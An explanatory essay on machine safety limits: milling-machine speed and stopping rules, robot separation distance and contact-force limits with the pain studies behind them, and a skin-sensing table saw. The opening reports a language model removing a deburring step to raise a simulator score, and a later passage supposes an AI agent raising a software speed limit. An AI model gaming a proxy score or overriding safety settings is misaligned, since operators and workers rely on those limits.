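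The score gives every square millimetre the same weight, whether it is on a decorative face or on the thin section that carries the load. A gouge that covers a small area can also be deep. The deepest gouge on each part averaged about 16 millimetres for GPT-6 Astra's programs and 19 millimetres for *MillBill*'s own, and measurements were capped at 20 millimetres.

In one *MillBill* example, a program gouged 7.5 percent of the surface, so the language model removed the deburring operation. The score rose from 92.5 to 99.9 percent. The repair was reasonable because the gouges disappeared with the operation. But the simulator doesn't represent burrs, so the score would be the same even if the real part had edges sharp enough to cut the person who picks it up.

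The designer may know what loads the bracket will carry, but the controller doesn't have that information. If the bracket breaks after two years, the report goes to the car maker or an accident investigator. An AI system that learns only from the mill's own data would never receive that report and would have no reason to stop using the faster program.

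## Speed limits for a milling machine with its door open

ISO 16090-1, the safety standard for milling machines that cut cold metal, contains numbers that a controller can check. The current edition is ISO's *Machine tools safety* (2022), which India has adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Machine Tools Safety* (2024). ISO 16090-1 takes precedence over general standards such as ISO 12100 where they differ, because it covers one kind of machine in detail.

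The standard lists permitted combinations of door position, operating mode, speed and a hand-held switch, and the machine may not make hazardous movements outside them. A controller can check all of these conditions without knowing where the operator's hands are. Like ISO 12100, the standard has no test for imminent injury.

### The operating modes

A mode of operation is a set of machine functions available only under certain protective measures. A person must select the mode by hand, and only authorised staff may have access to the selector, for example with a key. The three-axis mill with a sliding door must have an automatic mode and a setting mode. The manufacturer may add a manual intervention mode and a service mode.

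Automatic mode is for production. The mill can run at full speed, but the door has to be closed. If the machine is large enough for a person to walk into, the manufacturer also has to make sure nobody is inside when it starts.

In the other modes the mill can move with the door open, but usually only while the operator holds down a switch called an enabling device. Operators use setting mode to prepare a job, for example by touching the stock with a probe to find its exact position. Manual intervention mode can also run a program. Its typical uses include clearing chips that would scratch the workpiece and testing a program at higher speeds than setting mode allows. Service mode is for tasks such as calibration, and only service staff trained by the manufacturer or supplier may use it.

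| With the door open | Setting | Manual intervention | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear axis | 2 m/min, or steps of up to 10 mm | 5 m/min, or steps of up to 10 mm | Under 15 m/min without an enabling device, no figure with one |
| Rotary axis | 50 revolutions per minute, and 15 m/min at the rim | Same as setting | No separate figure |
| Spindle | Must stop within 2 turns | Must stop within 5 turns | Must stop within 5 turns |

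The two limits for rotary axes apply together. At 50 revolutions per minute, the rim of a table about 10 centimetres wide moves at 15 metres per minute, so any wider table has to turn more slowly. A half-metre table is limited to about 9.5 revolutions per minute.

When an operator switches from automatic mode to manual intervention, the machine must slow to the lower speed limits and start monitoring them before it allows the door to open. When the operator switches back, the door must close before the higher speeds become available.

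### One mode as a predicate

In manual intervention mode with the door open, a program may run only while all of the following are true:

- The operator is pressing the enabling device.
- Any moving linear axis is at or below 5 metres a minute, or moves in steps of at most 10 millimetres.
- Any moving rotary axis is within both of its limits.
- The spindle is no faster than the speed from which it can stop within five turns.
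- High-pressure coolant is off, and the tool changer is not running automatically.

The spindle limit depends on each machine's brakes. Suppose a spindle slows evenly from 6,000 revolutions a minute to zero in one second, which takes 50 turns. The number of turns grows with the square of the speed, so the spindle can run at about 1,900 revolutions a minute if it must stop within five turns, and about 1,200 if it must stop within two. The requirement applies to a spindle without a tool, and one holding a heavy cutter would take longer to stop.

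At 1,900 revolutions a minute, the edge of a 50-millimetre cutter moves at 5 metres a second. If the cutter has four teeth, up to 20 of them can pass a given point before it stops, which is easily enough to destroy a finger. The rule limits how long the danger lasts after the operator lets go. As a side effect, it allows a spindle with brakes four times as strong to turn twice as fast with the door open.

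This predicate adds the switch to the position and speed readings. The switch gives the controller a yes or no from someone who can see whether a hand is in the gap. It fails when the operator is watching the cutter instead of their other hand, or when a colleague reaches in from the side.

If only arms can reach the danger, as on this mill, the standard allows the ordinary control software to enforce the speed limits without separate safety monitoring, provided that this switch is highly reliable (performance level d). If a whole body can enter, the enforcement of the speed limit must itself be that reliable.

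An AI agent with access to the control's settings might be able to raise a speed limit that exists only in ordinary software. The standard requires that safety-related software be protected against unauthorised changes, and that users be unable to suspend a safety function through commands in a part program. These rules may not protect a speed limit in the ordinary control. Even if the agent could raise the limit, it could not press a physical switch.

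### The distance an axis travels before a person reacts

The operator needs time to notice a problem and release the switch. The standard does not specify a reaction time, and its notes on the spindle explicitly exclude the operator's response from the permitted number of turns. The table below assumes the operator takes half a second to react. The machine then takes 50 milliseconds to respond and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, as in the earlier stopping example.

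| Axis speed | Travel before release | Machine response and braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/min | 17 mm | 2 mm | 19 mm |
| 5 m/min | 42 mm | 6 mm | 48 mm |
| 15 m/min | 125 mm | 28 mm | 153 mm |

An adult finger is somewhat less than 20 millimetres thick, so even the setting speed is fast enough to crush one if the operator reacts only on feeling the contact. With a very quick reaction of a quarter of a second, the total distances at the two lower speeds are still about 10 and 27 millimetres.

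A low speed helps mainly by giving the operator time to pull back before contact. A 100-millimetre gap closes in 3 seconds at 2 metres a minute and in 1.2 seconds at 5, which is usually long enough if the operator is paying attention. The standard sets no speed for the 10-millimetre steps, but each command can close the gap by at most 10 millimetres, which helps if the operator looks before each step.

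Testing a program with the door open is a typical use of manual intervention mode, so an operator would likely use it to try out code from a language model. In the earlier example of a program without G43, the cutter should stop 5 millimetres above the stock but keeps going. At 5 metres a minute, it covers that distance in 0.06 seconds. An operator who waits to see whether it stops will react too late to save the cutter, though the collision will be much gentler than at full travel speed.

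### Different limits for impact and crushing

A moving part that hits someone in open space may push them aside, but it can crush them if there is a fixed part behind them. The standard therefore sets different speed limits for the two situations. A tool magazine, which stores the cutters not in use, may move at up to 15 metres a minute with its guard open if the only danger is that it could hit someone. If it could crush, shear or trap them, it must either move at no more than 2 metres a minute or be able to stop in less than 4 millimetres.

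| Moving part | Only impact possible | Crushing or shearing possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tool magazine or tool changer | 15 m/min | 2 m/min, or a stop within 4 mm |
| Mechanism that loads workpieces | 5 m/min | 2 m/min, or a stop within 4 mm |
| Station for setting up the next workpiece | 15 m/min | 5 m/min, or a stop within 4 mm |
| Motor-driven door | 25 m/min | 5 m/min |

These speeds apply when the operator holds an enabling device in one hand and selects the direction with the other. With the response time and braking assumed above, a part moving at about 3.7 metres a minute could still stop within 4 millimetres, so the stopping-distance option can allow a higher speed than the fixed limit of 2 metres a minute.

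The clauses allow the setting-up station to move two and a half times as fast as the tool magazine, although the type of injury is the same, without giving a reason. One possible reason is that operators have a better view at the setting-up station. The difference suggests that the figures partly reflect custom and negotiation, so an AI developer would be mistaken to treat 2 metres a minute as the speed at which crushing begins.

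For most of these parts, the manufacturer decides during design whether crushing is possible, and the controller applies the resulting limit. The door's speed limit changes as it closes, because the danger increases as the gap narrows. The door may travel at 25 metres a minute while the gap is wider than 300 millimetres, but must slow to 5 metres a minute once the gap is narrower. The controller can calculate the gap from the door's position. A door that closes automatically can instead have a limit on its force, such as 75 newtons.

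For the first three rows, the manufacturer can also replace the enabling device with a two-hand control, in which case the clauses set no speed limit. The part moves only while the operator presses two buttons, which are normally at least 260 millimetres apart and at least 100 millimetres from the danger. This comes closest to giving the controller the position of the operator's hands, but it provides no information about other people's hands.

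### The dispute over the enabling device

The British committee voted against the previous (2017) edition of the standard. BSI, the British standards body, had to publish the edition anyway because it is a member of the European standards organisation CEN, but it printed the committee's objections in the foreword to the British version, *Machine tools safety* (2018).

One objection concerned manual intervention mode. At the time, the standard let manufacturers omit the enabling device in this mode for ergonomic reasons if they used certain other technical measures. The committee thought this reduced protection even with those measures. It also complained that the standard had no clear list of circumstances in which the mode was acceptable, so manufacturers might supply it where it wasn't absolutely necessary. It considered the required protection a minimum that fell short of what was technically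 possible.

There are reasonable arguments against requiring the operator to hold down a switch while the machine runs with its door open. Someone making a single complicated part may have to watch the cut for hours, and pressing a switch for that long is painful. The operator may also need both hands to adjust settings.

The 2022 edition is in line with the British committee's view on the main point. ISO states in the foreword that this mode now always requires an enabling device. ISO also renamed the modes from "mode of safe operation" to "mode of operation". Manufacturers may provide manual intervention only if a task requires working with a guard open or another protective device suspended. The standard gives only "typical" examples of such tasks, so it still lacks the clear list that the committee wanted.

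Service mode is less strict. An axis that stays under 15 metres a minute, three times the limit in manual intervention mode, can move without an enabling device if a highly reliable function monitors its speed, and several axes may move at once. This is presumably allowed because service staff are trained, but a controller can check only whether someone has the right key.

A note in the clause on manual intervention also reopens part of the dispute. Under the note, manufacturers may provide an additional mode with further protective measures, because long jobs can make an enabling device impractical. According to the note, machining processes vary too much for the committee to standardise such a mode, but a technical report with examples is in preparation.

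The new edition is probably an improvement for ordinary work, because manufacturers can no longer leave the switch out of the standard mode. But there are now no common numerical limits for the long, complicated jobs that caused the problem. Each manufacturer has to set its own through a risk assessment, which leaves room for judgement.

### When stopping is not safe

The operator might release the enabling device only after the table has trapped their hand against the clamp. The standard permits a kind of stop that keeps the motor powered to resist any outside force, so a colleague may be unable to push the table away.

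The 2017 edition had a separate clause on releasing trapped people, as the contents list in the BSI version shows. The 2022 edition has no such clause, but it requires the manufacturer to include instructions for releasing trapped people where necessary. It also has rules to prevent people from being locked inside large machines, such as requiring a way to open the door from inside.

The standard provides for automatic retreat of a few machine parts. An operator who has to steady a workpiece by hand while a powered clamp closes controls the clamp with a three-position foot switch. Pressing the switch all the way down, as a person in pain might do, triggers an emergency stop or opens the clamp. Some motor-driven doors reopen when they meet an obstacle. Retreat works here because opening is nearly always the safe direction for a clamp or a door. A mill's table has no such direction, since moving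 it away from one person's hand could press it against someone else's.

On a vertical axis, only a brake or similar device holds up the spindle head once the motor loses power. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns that wear or oil can weaken the brake until the axis falls, and that even a working brake lets the axis sag slightly before it engages. A freely falling object drops about 12 millimetres in 50 milliseconds, though friction in the drive would normally make the sag smaller.

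Manufacturers can add a second brake, a counterweight, or a locking device that limits the axis's fall to 50 millimetres. Many designs also require an automatic brake test. On a machine with one motor and one brake, the motor pushes against the closed brake with 1.3 times the maximum weight of the axis for at least one second. The test normally runs once per eight-hour shift if operators load the machine by hand, or every 48 hours if loading is automatic. A machine that fails must pass a new test before it resumes work.

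The brake test is a good predicate. The controller applies a known force, measures whether the axis moves, and prevents the machine from running if it does. It can do this with the door closed, before anyone is exposed. But the result applies only to the brake, and the standard still requires a warning sign at the machine, for example "Do not stay underneath the vertical axis!"

An AI system that monitors a mill therefore can't assume that cutting the power is always safe when it is in doubt. If an operator is reaching under the spindle head, stopping the axis and keeping the motor on may be safer. If a hand is already trapped, the best action depends on where the hand is, and the standard leaves that decision to people.

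### Broken cutters and the strength of the guard

The standard relies on the guard to stop fragments of a broken cutter, so it specifies how strong the guard must be. The designer takes the largest tool diameter that fits the spindle, B, and the highest spindle speed in turns per second, n. The speed at the edge of the tool is v = πBn. The designer treats the fragment as a steel projectile with a mass m of 0.1 kilograms and an energy of mv²/2.

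If the largest tool is 125 millimetres wide and the spindle reaches 12,000 revolutions a minute, the edge moves at about 79 metres a second and the projectile has about 308 joules of kinetic energy. In the standard's examples, steel 1.5 millimetres thick withstood 320 joules. New polycarbonate, the clear plastic in many machine windows, withstood 500 joules when 6 millimetres thick and 1,125 joules when 12 millimetres thick.

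To test a guard, engineers use a compressed-air gun to fire a projectile at the guard's weakest point. The guard passes if it only bulges or has a crack visible from one side. It fails if the crack goes all the way through, the projectile penetrates, or the window comes loose.

Coolant, cleaning agents and scratches can weaken a guard's polycarbonate windows after the guard has passed its test, so the manufacturer has to tell users when to inspect and replace them. The door switch gives the same signal whether a window is new or ten years old. A controller could track a window's age, but only if somebody enters the installation date.

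The projectile is also lighter than many things that can come loose. The aluminium blank in the Cluj-Napoca experiment weighed a little over 300 grams, about three times as much. This does not show that a guard would fail, because the blank's energy would depend on how the cutter threw it. But the British committee also objected that the 2017 edition had not properly considered the ejection of workpieces. The 2022 edition calls this hazard significant and states that no guard can be guaranteed to contain every object.

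Changing a program can also change a fragment's energy. ChatGPT increased the spindle speed by up to 25 percent, which gives the same fragment from the same cutter up to 56 percent more energy. The guard should withstand this, because the designer has to assume the machine's top speed, but the cutter has its own speed limit, which may be lower. The standard requires the machine to stay within that limit, and its notes identify incorrect tool data as the most common source of failure.

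The open-door spindle limit also reduces the energy of fragments. A 100-gram piece from the edge of a 50-millimetre cutter would have about 1.2 joules at the 1,900 revolutions a minute calculated earlier, compared with 34 joules at 10,000. A fragment with 1.2 joules could still injure an eye.

### Interlocks that people defeat

All of these rules depend on an accurate door signal. *Reducing Waste in Healthcare through Occupational Safety and Health Measures*, an interview study of manufacturing in Taiwan, reports that employers or workers at some firms dismantle protective devices or switch them off to increase production, which often leads to injuries. The interviews don't establish what share of machines is affected.

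ISO 16090-1 lists a motive for defeating protective equipment among the possible consequences of repetitive work, and its planning figures make that motive easy to understand. For jobs of up to ten minutes on a hand-loaded mill, designers can assume that the operator opens the door every five minutes, 16 hours a day, 300 days a year. That is 57,600 openings a year, so saving a few seconds on each would add up to days of production.

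Manufacturers must make interlocks hard to defeat, and they can also remove some of the reasons people try. If operators need to look at the cut more than once a shift, the machine must have a window or another way to see it without opening the door. The work area must also be well lit.

A defeated door switch can signal that the door is closed when it is open. The mill then runs at production speed with no enabling device, and an AI system that relies on the same signal has no basis for stopping it. Other data may reveal the problem. If the part counter on a hand-loaded mill keeps rising but the signal never shows the door opening, the signal is faulty, and a program could check for that pattern every few minutes.

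## Distance and force limits for robots that work beside people

A mill runs at full speed only behind a closed door, but the robot that loads it may work beside the operator without a fence. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives two conditions that a controller can check for such robots. One requires that a person never be too close to a moving robot. The other allows the robot to touch people but limits the force of the contact.

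Both conditions are now part of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot installations. The new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), avoids the term "collaborative robot" and applies "collaborative" only to a whole application, including the robot, workpiece and program. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new texts in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The distance formula is now in a binding annex. The force and pressure limits kept their 2016 values and are in an annex that is only guidance, but the main text refers to them, and companies that install robots must now measure contact forces and pressures.

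### When a person is too close

The protective separation distance is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any moving, hazardous part of the robot system. It has to be long enough for the robot to stop before the two meet, so the formula adds up everything that can shorten the gap:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is how far the person can walk towards the robot before the robot stops. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the formula uses 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk. Sr is how far the robot moves during the system's reaction time, and Ss is how far it moves while braking. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

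Suppose the loading robot moves towards the operator at 1 metre a second. The camera and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly to a standstill in 0.3 seconds. The last three values in the table are assumptions.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach (Sh) | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s | 640 mm |
| Robot's travel before braking (Sr) | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 100 mm |
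| Robot's travel while braking (Ss) | half of 1 m/s × 0.3 s | 150 mm |
| Intrusion distance (C) | assumed | 100 mm |
| Error in the person's position (Zd) | assumed | 50 mm |
| Error in the robot's position (Zr) | assumed | 1 mm |
| Total | | 1,041 mm |

The person's walking accounts for more than 60 percent of the total distance. A slower robot needs less distance mainly because it stops sooner, which leaves the person less time to approach.

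A controller can also solve the formula for speed. If the robot brakes at a, the reaction time is T, the person walks at h, and D is the sum of the last three terms, the highest permitted speed at a distance S is:

v = √(h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − D)) − aT − h

In the example, the robot may move at up to 0.58 metres a second when the operator is 70 centimetres away, and up to 0.3 at 50 centimetres. At about 31 centimetres, it must stand still. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives a similar speed limit for software that changes a robot's path as people move.

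Published calculations with this formula are not always sound. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of only 0.236 metres for a UR10e robot arm moving at 5 metres a second, before adding the intrusion distance and the error in the person's position. It assumes that the arm stops in 100 milliseconds and travels 50 millimetres while stopping, but an arm that brakes evenly from that speed in that time travels 250 millimetres. Using 250 millimetres raises the result to 0.436 metres.

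*Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates the robot's travel using half its top speed, to allow for braking. Half speed is correct if the arm brakes evenly, but the arm may still be moving at full speed during the reaction time. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a separation distance of about 800 millimetres for a smaller arm at half a metre a second, but measures it from the robot's base. If the arm reaches 500 millimetres towards the person, the gap between them is only about 300 millimetres.

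The separation distance suits a controller because it relies on quantities that can be measured or fixed in advance. It is also cautious, since it is meant to prevent all contact with the moving robot, even harmless contact. But it only works if the sensor detects the person. If a camera misses someone behind a stack of pallets, the controller has no distance to compare and keeps the robot at full speed. Someone who runs or stumbles can also approach faster than 1.6 metres a second. And the formula doesn't cover a workpiece that slips from the gripper and flies beyond the arm's reach.

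The distance formula also has no terms for injury, who the person is, or what they are doing. A robot arm wrapped in foam needs the same distance as one holding a drill if both stop equally fast.

### When a contact is too hard

The other condition, called power and force limiting, allows contact but limits how hard it can be. As with milling machines, ISO treats clamping and impact separately. It calls a contact quasi-static if the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand between the gripper and the mill's table, and transient if the body part can recoil.

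The specification has limits for 29 points on the body. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, list the limits for clamping, some of which are in this table:

| Body point | Force (newtons) | Pressure (newtons per square centimetre) |
|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 130 |
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 110 |
| Neck muscle | 150 | 140 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 120 |
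| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
| Index fingertip, dominant hand | 140 | 300 |
| Back of the other hand | 140 | 190 |
| Kneecap | 220 | 220 |

A force of 140 newtons is roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The specification allows twice that, 280 newtons, in a brief impact on the hand.

The robot must respect both the force limit and the pressure limit, because the same force hurts more over a smaller contact area. In *Human-Robot Collaboration*, a report for the German accident insurers, Behrens and Pliske (2019) explain that the permitted force grows in proportion to the contact area until it reaches the force limit, and then stays constant. For the back of the hand, it reaches the limit at 140 newtons divided by 190 newtons per square centimetre, or about 0.74 square centimetres. A bolt head that touches the hand over 0.2 square centimetres may press with no more than 38 newtons. Even that assumes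 uniform pressure under the bolt head, but in practice the pressure is likely to be higher at the edges.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot can measure a contact force only after it touches someone, so planning software needs a limit it can apply before contact. ISO/TS 15066 provides a simple model that converts the force limit into a speed limit.

The model treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. Compressing a spring until it pushes back with force F takes an energy of F²/2k. The energy of the collision is mv²/2, where v is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other. The mass m combines the robot's effective mass, r, with that of the body part, b, as m = rb/(r + b). If all the energy goes into the spring, the highest permitted speed is:

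v = F/√(mk)

InMotion's *Cobot Safety* gives the stiffness for hands and fingers as 75 newtons per millimetre. If the moving robot acts like a mass of 15 kilograms and a free hand like 0.6 kilograms, the effective mass in the collision is 0.58 kilograms, and the force reaches the impact limit of 280 newtons at a speed of 1.35 metres a second. Doubling the robot's mass lowers this speed only to 1.33 metres a second, because the robot knocks the light hand aside either way.

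If the hand is lying on the mill's table, it can't recoil, so the calculation uses the robot's full 15 kilograms. To keep even the initial peak below the clamping limit of 140 newtons, the robot has to slow to about 0.13 metres a second, a tenth of the speed for a hand that can recoil. That is about 8 metres a minute, somewhat faster than a mill's axis may move in manual intervention mode with the door open. The motors also have to stop pushing, because the model includes only the energy of motion.

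The correct speed therefore depends on whether something hard is behind the hand. A planner may have the table's location, but usually not that of a toolbox somebody has just put there. Assuming that the hand could be clamped anywhere is cautious, but it makes the robot very slow. Hartmann and colleagues expect that distance monitoring will often remain better for jobs that need higher speeds.

The model's stiffness values are also uncertain. Fraunhofer IFF, the German research institute where Behrens works, reports that nobody had verified them experimentally before its follow-up study. If a hand is twice as stiff as the model assumes, the force at a given speed is about 41 percent higher than predicted. The institute also warns against combining new force limits with the old stiffness values, because robot tests would then give wrong results and could put workers' health at risk.

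The force of a collision also depends on where the robot is in its workspace. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two robot arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a device that measured the impact. The forces varied by more than 100 percent within the workspace and tended to be higher close to the robot's base and low down. The specification's formula doesn't account for these differences because it gives one maximum speed for the whole workspace. Svarny and colleagues propose replacing the formula with a map of collision forces built from measurements.

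### Who took part in the experiments

The pressure limits for clamping come from the University of Mainz, where researchers measured when 100 people began to feel pain at the 29 body points, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. The committee had to rely on earlier literature for the force limits. Behrens and Pliske describe most of the limits as provisional, because no complete set of verified values existed when ISO published the specification.

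Behrens and Pliske ran studies in Magdeburg from 2015 to 2019 with 112 men and women of working age. To imitate clamping, an experimenter turned a hand crank that slowly pressed a rod against the volunteer's body. The volunteer moved a switch when the pressure became slightly painful, and the rod sprang back. To imitate an impact, the researchers used a pendulum that struck the same point a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before the blow.

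The limits are less protective than the phrase "pain threshold" suggests. ISO sets them at the third quartile of the measured thresholds, so about three out of four volunteers had already reported pain by the time the limit was reached.

Later studies also found pain at much lower pressures than the Mainz study did. Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz clamping tests with the same equipment on a control group of 11 people. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 South Korean men at 15 body points. Han and colleagues later tested another 40 men at all 29 points. The table compares third quartiles, in newtons per square centimetre.

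| Body point | ISO limit | Magdeburg, 11 people | South Korea, 90 men | South Korea, 40 men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 124 | 61 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 40 | 91 | 39 |
| Palm, non-dominant hand | 260 | 70 | 119 | 87 |
| Back of the same hand | 190 | 180 | 234 | 148 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 80 | 94 | 71 |
| Shin | 220 | 210 | 145 | 87 |

In all three later studies, the thresholds for the palm and thigh were less than half the ISO limit. The agreement is better on the back of the hand, where there is little flesh over the bone. When Behrens and Pliske compared forces instead of pressures, their results were much closer to those from Mainz, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers measured or analysed pressure. Behrens and Pliske don't believe that the Mainz values represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they strongly recommend replacing them. Their control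 group of 11 is small, but the South Korean results support their findings on the fleshy parts of the body.

ISO nevertheless kept the 2016 values in the 2025 edition. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from the German accident insurers, says the latest version is meant to include verified limits in the standard. The standard doesn't yet include them for several parts of the body.

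The rule for impacts is also rough. In Magdeburg, the force at which an impact became painful was between 1.1 times the painful clamping force, at the temple, and 2.8 times, at a finger joint. For the back of the non-dominant hand the ratio was 1.8, close to the factor of two that the specification uses for hands. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes a later impact trial with 37 people, two body points and two contact surfaces. Its results differed considerably from those of earlier studies. The researchers attribute the difference to the studies' different contact conditions.

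### Pain in place of injury

Park and colleagues give two reasons why ISO based its force limits on pain. First, accurate data on the forces that cause mild injuries did not exist, and experiments to collect them would raise practical and ethical problems. Second, pain begins at a lower load than mild injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone.

The evidence mostly supports this. Park and colleagues had a dermatologist examine 4,050 photographs of the skin after volunteers had reached their pain threshold. The pressure had left a dent in 43.8 percent of cases and redness in 30.8 percent, and there were four scratches. The marks usually disappeared within minutes or hours, and nobody reported any the next day, but ISO 12100 counts even a scratch as harm.

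Han and colleagues continued pressing until the men could no longer bear the pain. The table compares forces from a blunt contact, in newtons, again using third quartiles.

| Body point | ISO limit | Pain begins | Most the men could bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 36 | 110 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 50 | 246 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 37 | 149 |
| Pelvic bone | 180 | 67 | 178 |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 140 | 96 | 460 |
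| Kneecap | 220 | 136 | 323 |

At most points the ISO limit lies between the onset of pain and the most the men could bear. At the pelvic bone, however, the permitted 180 newtons slightly exceeds what three quarters of the men could tolerate.

Few of the men had bruises afterwards, and a specialist found that none needed hospital treatment. Most still had some pain at the breastbone and the lowest neck vertebra one or two days later, but only when somebody pressed there. According to the paper's text, no skin reaction reached grade 3, which includes severe redness and purple bruising, but the captions of two sample photographs mention grade 3.

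Han and colleagues conclude that robots could use the maximum bearable pain as their limit and become more productive at little extra risk. In the energy model, speed is proportional to force, so raising the limit for the back of the hand from 140 to 460 newtons would let the robot move more than three times as fast.

That is a lot to base on a test of 40 healthy men in their twenties who had rested and eaten beforehand. Small studies on volunteers suggest that bruising or swelling starts at roughly three times the load at which pain begins. On the back of the hand, the highest bearable force was almost five times the load at which pain begins, so the higher limit might permit bruises. It would also let a robot cause nearly unbearable pain, which few employers would want even if it left no mark.

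Still, the study shows that pain is a fairly cautious proxy for injury to a healthy hand. It may not be cautious enough for people who feel less pain, for example because of nerve damage from diabetes, since they may not notice that the robot is injuring them.

### Knives, faces and repeated contact

Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot manufacturer Universal Robots presented the specification at a safety conference in 2016. According to Control Design, she asked whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is an acceptable collaborative application. The pressure limit partly answers this. A blade edge 0.05 millimetres wide that touches the skin along 10 millimetres has a contact area of 0.005 square centimetres. A force of 1 newton, the weight of about 100 grams, then produces 200 newtons per square centimetre, which is above the limit for the back of the hand.

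But a knife cuts mainly by sliding, and the experiments only pressed rounded or soft objects straight down. The same problem arises with a freshly milled part whose edges still have burrs. A robot may pass its contact test with an empty gripper and then cut someone while holding the part.

ISO is drafting a separate report on contact with moving machine parts in general. The draft has a category for sliding, but its evaluation requires a contact area of at least 0.8 square centimetres, so a blade would be far too narrow to be covered.

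Neither condition includes heat. A robot can hold a hot workpiece against someone's arm with 5 newtons of force and stay within every force and pressure limit. The 2025 ISO standard uses a hot metal bolt as an example of a small but harmful load, in contrast to a large box of paper tissues. Designers must address hot surfaces under other requirements, and the standard doesn't cover hazards from loads such as molten metal or acid.

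The 29 body points do not include the eyes, nose or throat. The closest are the forehead, temple, jaw muscle and back of the neck. Park and colleagues left out the face, except the forehead, to avoid damaging thin skin. The physicians in Magdeburg ruled out tests on the neck muscle because pressure on nearby nerves could make a volunteer lose consciousness. Behrens and Pliske instead used other data to estimate a clamping limit of 60 newtons for the neck muscle, compared with the 150 newtons ISO allows.

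The practical answer is to keep robots away from people's heads. A manual for ABB's CRB 15000 robot, on ManualsLib, advises designing the application so that a person's head and neck are never exposed to hazards. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard adds a requirement for a specific risk assessment for contact with the face or head. A planner could enforce a minimum distance from the head and a force limit for the hands if its camera can distinguish the head from the hands. But when operators bend down to look at something, their heads are where their hands normally are.

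The limits also fit some people better than others. Both South Korean studies tested only men, who can bear more pressure than women at some parts of the body before it hurts. In the study by Park and colleagues, men under 30 had pain thresholds 3 to 33 percent lower than older men, depending on the body point. Individual differences were much larger. On the neck muscle, one man felt pain at 24 newtons per square centimetre and another only at 447.

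The trials mostly excluded people with chronic illnesses, some of whom work in factories. ISO restricts the standard to workplaces with limited or no public access, where only working adults are allowed near the robot. A visiting child is therefore outside its scope but within that of ISO 12100.

For robots that work all day, repeated contact is perhaps the largest gap in the evidence. The volunteers experienced a handful of presses or a short series of blows at each point, often with a rest in between. A loading robot could bump an operator's forearm 200 times a shift with every bump within the limit, and these experiments don't show how that would affect the arm after a month. ISO's draft report does sort contacts by frequency as well as type.

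The clamping limit has a similar problem because it doesn't restrict how long the force lasts. The test rod sprang back as soon as the volunteer felt pain, but a robot that has stopped with its gripper on someone's hand may keep pressing unless the designer has added a rule that makes it let go. At 139 newtons, it would still be within the limit after an hour.

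## A table saw that stops when it touches skin

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. In 2004 SawStop began selling a saw whose blade stops within milliseconds of touching a finger. The saw monitors a signal that changes when the blade touches a person but not when it cuts dry wood. This signal is much closer to direct evidence of injury than a door switch or a speed reading.

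The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates products for home use, later proposed requiring this kind of protection on all new table saws. It set the worst acceptable injury at a cut 3.5 millimetres deep.

### Detection, braking and retraction

CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017), the first version of the proposal, describes a device that puts a small electrical signal on the blade and monitors it continuously. The human body conducts electricity, so the signal changes when someone touches the blade. If the change exceeds a set limit, the device releases a spring that forces an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops, its momentum drives it down below the table, and the motor switches off. This typically takes less than 5 milliseconds from detection. Afterwards the owner has to replace the brake cartridge and often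 the blade.

A finger moving at 1 metre a second travels 1 millimetre per millisecond, so the saw has roughly 3.5 milliseconds to keep the cut within the limit. If a 40-tooth blade turns at 4,000 revolutions a minute, about nine teeth pass the finger in that time.

Bosch's REAXX saw, released in 2016, detected contact in the same way but used a small combustion charge to push the blade below the table, where it coasted to a stop undamaged.

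The controller in each of these saws checks only whether the signal has changed by more than a set amount, and does not measure a wound. The connection between that change and injury comes from a laboratory test with an artificial finger.

### How the Commission chose its numbers

CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the revised proposal, sets out the test. The blade spins at its maximum height while a probe moves towards it at 1 metre a second, about 15 millimetres above the table. The saw passes if it cuts no more than 3.5 millimetres into the probe.

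The depth limit is based on scans of fingers, which UL, an American organisation that writes product safety standards, used to find how deep the critical tissue lies. At the tip of the little finger, the nerves and arteries are on average 4.3 millimetres below the surface. CPSC reports that UL therefore put the boundary between simple and serious cuts at 4 millimetres. Simple cuts generally heal without complications, while deeper ones may require microsurgery. CPSC staff subtracted 0.5 millimetres from that depth because the probe represents the flesh under the outermost layer of skin.

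Because 4.3 millimetres is an average, some people's nerves are probably less than 4 millimetres deep. A 3.5-millimetre cut is still harm under ISO 12100, and it is far worse than the contact that the pain limits for robots allow. The Commission was trying to prevent only injuries that need a surgeon.

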